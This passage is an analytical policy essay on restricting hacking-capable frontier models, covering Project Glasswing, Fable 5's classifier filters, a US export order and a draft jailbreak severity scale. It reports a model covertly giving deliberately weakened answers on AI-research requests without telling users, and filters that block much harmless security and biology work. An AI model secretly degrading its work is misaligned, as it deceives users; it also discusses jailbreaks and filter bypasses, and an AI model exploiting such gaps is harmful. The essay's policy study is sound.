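The supply of strong open models depends on China continuing to allow it. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

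AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API. The draft also exempts technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. This is lenient, but officials could still refuse a licence before the weights become public. The United States reportedly does not even include open models in its voluntary review of new frontier models.

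*China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the restrictions could cover models with two trillion or more parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The exemption would protect K3, but its successor might need permission.

Beijing may not use this power much. Chinese companies have warned regulators that tight controls would lose them customers abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. In July Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in one speech, and Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Until the government adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

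### What a head start is worth

The objection that other models will soon match a restricted one is stronger against long restrictions than short ones, and the measured lag helps show when a restriction is too long. If open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, defenders with early access to the best closed models have roughly 17 to 30 weeks before everyone can download something similar. The 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated falls within that range, though their figure is shaky.

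Developers of the most capable models also still have something to withhold. In the joint British and US tests, K3 never achieved full control of a target program in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20. That advantage may not last, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

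Defenders can easily waste the time, however. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model therefore doesn't need to match the frontier at finding flaws, because a published fix shows where to look. Defenders who use a frontier model to find hundreds of flaws, but take weeks to deliver the repairs, may make it easier for attackers to build such attacks.

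A head start is most useful to organisations that can fix their software and deliver updates quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that an open system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

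The hospital also needs access before the open model arrives. A company that limits its model to fifty security firms for six months may use up its whole lead over open models before most defenders have tried it. Releasing the model to everyone with strong filters would reach more defenders in time, provided the filters stop attackers and still let defenders work. Hugging Face found during its own breach that filters sometimes block defenders.

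## Claude Mythos Preview: a model released only to selected defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it did not plan to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Landolt and colleagues recommend this kind of head start in theory, and Anthropic tried it while competitors were close behind and volunteer programmers were doing many of the repairs.

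### From internal use to the announcement

In February 2026 Anthropic began using an early version of the model to look for flaws in open-source software, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which reproduces text Anthropic published in May. Many partners had the model for several weeks before the April announcement, so outside access probably began in March.

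*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic's own team. In one experiment, the team asked models to write exploits (working attacks) for a set of known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any. Anthropic engineers with no security training also had Mythos Preview search overnight for ways to take over a machine remotely, and by morning they had a complete attack.

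Some of the flaws were very old. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general progress in coding and reasoning, which supports the premise that dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A company that improves a model's programming so it can sell a better product also makes the model better at hacking, and has to block that use afterwards.

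Anthropic explains in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it did not yet trust its safeguards against dangerous use. It plans to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried less about the model's skill at finding software flaws than about its ability to turn those flaws into complete attacks.

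### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had eleven named launch partners: the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and nine technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Broadcom, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

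Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and staging test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days what it had learned.

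Confidentiality agreements at first limited what the programme's members could tell outsiders. Tech Brew reports that the members had asked for these agreements themselves, and that Anthropic later loosened them so that members could share findings with other companies and the public.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also forecast that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of this class and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark has only just passed, but OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so at least one competitor got there earlier than forecast.

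### How far ahead the model was

Independent tests support much of what Anthropic claimed about the model's ability to carry out attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but the simulated networks had weak defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

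Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had also launched by then, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because several published comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

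Taken literally, this means the trend predicted a public model as skilled at attacks as Mythos Preview in about November 2026. Restricting Mythos Preview for seven months would have offset its jump ahead of the trend, and defenders would have faced roughly what they might have expected anyway.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, got five reports from Mythos Preview. Only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview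 found more than those tools had.

### Being shown the code

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's account came from Aisle, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major find. Only one model worked out the whole of the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another worked out part of it.

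Picking out a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it unaided, because someone has already done the searching. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions (separate blocks of code) and one of them has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also raises a false alarm on one sound function in ten, would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. Somebody would have to check them all. (These figures are invented.)

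The small models had this weakness. After a reader raised the point, Aisle gave them the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Of the six models that tried it three times, three wrongly reported a flaw every time, and only one was right every time.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times to search for flaws, for just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Skill at building exploits helps with the search, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms.

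Fort acknowledges most of these limits. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search before a model analyzes the code in detail, as Anthropic's did by first ranking files by how likely they were to contain flaws. AISLE reports that its full system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished scanning it. This is better evidence than the test on selected code, although it comes from a company with a competing system to promote.

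The Aisle results therefore weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, and they suggest that defenders without access could have done more with the models they had. They are much weaker evidence against Anthropic's reason for the restriction, because Fort tested only whether small models could reason about an attack, not whether they could build a working one. He also accepts that exploitation may depend more on the best models.

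### Flaws found, flaws fixed

Companies used their early access to find flaws in software they owned. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of May 22, reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total, but does not give the number fixed.

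Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. They come from the May report, from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quotes the dashboard as it stood at the time, and from the dashboard's November version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
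| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found. By then the programme had run for 30 weeks, longer than the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

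Maintainers are probably doing better than this, because Anthropic misses some repairs they make without announcing them. Some reports are also mistaken or unimportant. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compares severity ratings about five months after the launch. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, reviewers hired by Anthropic had given exactly the same rating as Claude 89% of the time. The maintainers know better which parts of their code an attacker can reach, so their lower figure seems more reliable. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches when its detailed ledger listed only 202.

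People still have to check and repair the flaws, and this is the slow part of the work. Anthropic's November figures show that outside firms had checked 1,862 of the reports before they went to maintainers. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 without that check, so volunteers often have to find out whether a flaw is real before they can write and test a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

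In the three weeks before the May report, companies using the public model Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws through Anthropic's Claude Security tool. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. But the comparison weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview, because it suggests that many defenders needed staff and good tools more than the most powerful model. A longer head start would help open-source projects only if somebody also paid for more people or more automation to do the repairs.

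### The organisations left outside

All eleven launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, though Retail Banker International reports that Bank of America had access from the beginning and other US banks got it later.

European banks did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reports that Michael Theurer, Germany's chief banking supervisor, urged European governments to ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access. In May, Payment Expert (2026) wrote that it understood no European institution was in the group with access, although regulators would probably learn what the group had found. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank, quoted by Start Magazine, confirmed that euro area banks had no access and told them that this was "no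 excuse for inertia".

On April 16 Anthropic's UK head promised British banks access to Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Three months later they still could not use it, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. In the meantime the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newer models, so the company may not have been free to keep its promise.

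Some foreign institutions did not have to wait for access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in April, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access in June. About 200 organisations then had access, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many were foreign.

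This fits the order Leicht predicted, with American firms first and most foreigners later. The confirmation is weak because Leicht wrote after the April launch and partly generalised from it. The June expansion came eight weeks after the launch, sooner than his forecast would suggest for trusted foreign organisations. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion, but there is no sign that the government asked for anything in return.

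Smaller firms were at a disadvantage everywhere. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with that reach is a sensible way to ration a scarce defensive tool, because one repair in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But it does little for a small company's own code or a local hospital with badly configured machines. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

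Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Some partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over competitors as well as over hackers. Independent researchers could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removed some safeguards from its public models for legitimate security work but did not at first include Mythos Preview.

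### A leak on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information leaked earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

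The group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos was not using it for hacking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg based its report on documents it saw and one anonymous source. If the report is right, the restriction failed almost at once. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have had a stronger motive to get in and would not have told a reporter.

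Still, access by a few intruders is more limited than a general release. Anthropic kept control of the servers and could shut the group out once it knew about them, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights. The leak also shows a risk of sharing even among trusted defenders, because every new organisation brings employees and suppliers whom Anthropic has to trust.

### Wider access through narrower products

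In August, Anthropic let more people benefit from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without letting them prompt it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have the model scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to build an attack. Security companies were to put the model inside their own products in the same way. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to people securing open-source software.

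This makes misuse harder, but a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to attackers. Anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it for scanning, so the arrangement depends on checking that customers scan only code they own.

On October 6, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams can now apply for Mythos models directly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two thirds less than Mythos Preview cost.

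Mythos Preview never became generally available. Fable 5, the first generally available model of its class, came out on June 9, 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. But Anthropic blocked risky security work on Fable 5, and in December, eight months after Mythos Preview's launch, the full hacking abilities are still limited to vetted users.

### OpenAI's choices and the effect of rivalry

OpenAI also restricted hacking abilities, but it sold GPT-5.5 widely and limited only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, to researchers and organisations it had vetted. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, they could use this version to look for bugs, study malware and analyse attacks. OpenAI also ran a security initiative called Daybreak, which Epoch AI says added to the surge in spending on finding flaws.

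GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes experts at the International Monetary Fund who thought OpenAI's approach put more weight on equipping defenders quickly and at scale. OpenAI also saw an opportunity in Europe. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for national governments, wrote to the European Commission. Payment Expert reported this in an article contrasting the two companies' openness.

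By June, Axios was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as converging. OpenAI already had a working system with one version for the public and another for vetted defenders, while Anthropic was still preparing a formal programme for its Mythos models. George Liu, who enrolled in both companies' programmes, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's later programme resembles OpenAI's.

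In the first two months of the restriction, the Glasswing partners still had a stronger model for building attacks than attackers who relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was public and strong at hacking, but it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks on Epoch AI's index.

Rivalry may have shortened the restriction. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Fable 5 came out a week later, which looks hasty. Axios noted that both companies were considering a stock market listing, which gave them a reason to sell their best models.

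The safeguards offer another explanation. Anthropic had said on June 2 that the difficult part was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were not very precise. They sent risky questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that they would also catch some legitimate security work. Anthropic could therefore have released Fable 5 safely without solving that problem. The company has not publicly linked the date to a competitor, so the evidence for a shortened restriction is mostly the timing.

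### Publicity and scarce chips

Some critics thought the restriction was partly a way of advertising the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt", but says the caution may be justified. It points out that a company with the best model has little to lose by creating a stir while it prepares a commercial launch. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

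Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the danger was credible. He checked the OpenBSD repair and found it was real, dated March 25, in code about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl who used to receive nonsensical AI-written security reports but had recently begun receiving many good ones.

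The discrepancies that Garrity found support Schneier's complaint about the figures. But the charge of publicity explains little by itself, because a restriction can be good marketing and still be justified. GPT-2 also had no record comparable to 271 repaired flaws in one browser.

A shortage of computing power is a more plausible second motive. Anthropic was very short of chips that spring, and the model was expensive. Serving 50 organisations takes far less capacity than serving the public. A company might also rather talk about safety than about its lack of chips. The $100 million in credits is only weak evidence against this, because Anthropic could control how quickly a few partners spent them.

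Later releases are better evidence. Liu reports that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore has enough chips to sell the model to the public, but still reserves its hacking abilities for people it has vetted. Scarce chips may have helped keep Mythos Preview off the market in April, but they cannot explain the later restriction.

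## Claude Fable 5: a public release withdrawn by government order

On June 9, 2026, two months after it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions. It sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with strong filters against misuse. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the filters on hacking, only to the defenders in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

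### One model, two versions

Anthropic screens Fable 5's requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that recognise dangerous subjects. When a classifier detects hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, the request goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. In the rest, customers got practically the same performance as from Mythos 5, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

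With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's offensive hacking tests, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters. Because of the filters, ordinary subscribers got Anthropic's best model for writing software but its second-best for questions about viruses.

Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 because it could not predict demand. Subscription plans were to include the model only until June 22, after which subscribers would pay extra until Anthropic had enough computing power. The shortage of chips made the model more expensive for regular users but did not keep anyone from using it.

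### The safety margin

Since attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, Anthropic sorts requests about security into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk work that professionals also do, such as building exploits or testing a network by breaking into it;
- low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other widely available tools can find;
- harmless work, such as debugging and installing patches.

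Fable 5's filters are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. Anthropic also set them to block much of the low-risk work and some harmless requests. It calls this extra blocked range the *safety margin* and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a hypothetical example, users send 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. If the filter blocks every score above 70, it misses ten dangerous requests and stops 500 harmless ones. If it blocks every score above 40, it misses one dangerous request and stops 5,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to widen the safety margin therefore stops nine more dangerous requests but also 4,500 more harmless ones. A more precise filter would ease this tradeoff, but it takes time to build.

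The margin also makes many jailbreaks less harmful. A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the filter usually unlocks something in the margin, which was probably harmless. A more serious one unlocks a single dangerous task, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole range of them. Outside researchers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic admitted at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks.

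This design hurt biologists most, because at launch Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for better filters would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. On August 7 it introduced a more precise filter, which cut switches to a weaker model in biology by about 85% in its tests. Even after the change, Fable 5 did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it was still of little use for developing drugs.

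In effect, Anthropic staged this release by subject. Everyone got the model at once, and Anthropic opened it up for biology two months later. This spreads the benefits faster than a release to fifty chosen companies, but makes some professions wait much longer than others.

### Limits on AI research

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. The model gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without notifying the user, rather than refusing them or passing them on. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety report and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

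Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits appalling. Dean Ball wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same.

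Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them, so these requests now go openly to an Opus model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it hid the limits so that it could launch quickly. Anthropic said a visible filter takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be more robust. Companies seldom admit so plainly to giving something up for speed, although Anthropic gave up openness rather than a safety test.

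Anthropic's stated motive was safety. It wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, a worry it had also described in a risk report in February. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, critics suspected that the company wanted to keep its best model from helping competitors.

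Either motive would lead to the same filter, so the filter alone doesn't settle the question. Anthropic offered or planned vetted access for hacking and biology but not for AI research, where one might also expect it if the company's only concern were careless developers. It also placed no matching limit on itself. Five days before the launch, it wrote that any slowdown in AI development would need worldwide coordination to keep the least cautious developers from catching up. A company that believes this has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to stay ahead of its rivals, and may not be able to separate the two itself.

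### Switched off for everyone

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launched both versions | Everyone | Project Glasswing members |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | None | None |
| June 26 | It exempted a list of organisations | None | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| June 30 | It withdrew the controls | None yet | The same US organisations |
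| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Everyone | The same, with others to follow |

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a government licence before any foreign person could use either model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they were. It included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

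Online services can block countries fairly easily, and Anthropic already barred users in China. Nationality is much harder to check. Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish a Canadian visiting Texas on business from an American at the next desk, and the order took effect at once, so by about 10 p.m. the company had cut off Americans too.

The government's partial reversal on June 26 avoided the problem by listing organisations instead of checking individuals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that these organisations could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

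### How serious was the bypass?

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its filters were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

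Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one demonstration of an attack. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

By that measure the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports similar conclusions from two security specialists. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they concerned defensive work.

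The order looks especially odd because Opus 4.6, which had no filters that blocked hacking and could produce the same demonstration, stayed on sale. Anthropic had added filters to Fable 5 so that it could sell the model to everyone, and the government then treated a gap in those filters as a reason to withdraw it. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases, since every company's safeguards have such gaps.

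The best reply is that Fable 5's filters restrict access to a model much more dangerous than Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic considered the unfiltered model too risky for the public, so if users could easily get past the filters, Fable 5 would carry the same risk. Anthropic's comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a determined attacker might have got further with the same method. But no tester is known to have done so, and Anthropic says that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. A few days' investigation would have been reasonable, but the bypass alone seems a weak reason to withdraw the model worldwide within hours.

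### Other reasons for the order

The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about Fable 5.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations for Mythos, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

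The way the government lifted the order suggests that it was worried about both foreign partners and the bypass. On June 26 it let only US organisations use Mythos 5 again, which fits the first concern. It allowed Fable 5 back worldwide four days later, once Anthropic had a new filter, which fits the second.

The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had called the bypass minor and refused to fix it. Officials told Axios they had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and had provided no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They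 screwed us* (2026).

Politics may also have played a part. The government and Anthropic were already in court over military uses of Anthropic's models, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether officials were acting on objective security concerns, CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

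### What defenders lost

Stamos organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. He told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". According to SC Media, the letter described models like Mythos as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

The letter's criticisms of Amazon's report were well supported. Its argument about exploitation was less convincing, since Epoch AI's index had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, and Mythos 5 was slightly stronger. Fable 5 returned within three weeks and could still do some defensive work, so the precedent was less severe than Stamos had feared. But Moussouris correctly predicted that no fix would leave the model as useful to defenders as before.

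Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admits that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. A user may therefore get much the same help from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards stop the request. The filter probably did more to end the dispute than to hinder attackers.

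### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government as it brought Fable 5 back:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own staff to help them test.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
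- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary safety standard for the whole industry.

Some of this formalised what Anthropic was already doing, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received what it understood as permission, but still had to withdraw the model. In the launch game, by contrast, a company can avoid a recall by holding its model back for more testing. Other companies have less reason to prepare carefully if they conclude that preparation does little to prevent a recall.

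### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. Breadth: for how many different kinds of attack does it work?
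3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the trick?

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

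Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that Amazon found would probably get level 0 too.

This makes marginal risk the deciding question, as DeepSeek's later release rules do, and it has the same weakness, because the baseline rises with each new public model. The companies that drafted the scale would also benefit from low scores. Anthropic promised to start work immediately on countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks, but officials would still have to decide how to respond to a given score, including when to take a model off the market.

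### Sharing at one government's discretion

Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A government letter to the company ended their access in one evening, including in allied countries that had no part in the decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the episode will strengthen demands for home-grown AI and may push more countries towards open-weight models. A group of British companies had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Few countries could build a model as good as Fable 5, but a hospital or a ministry may prefer a weaker model if it can count on keeping access to it.

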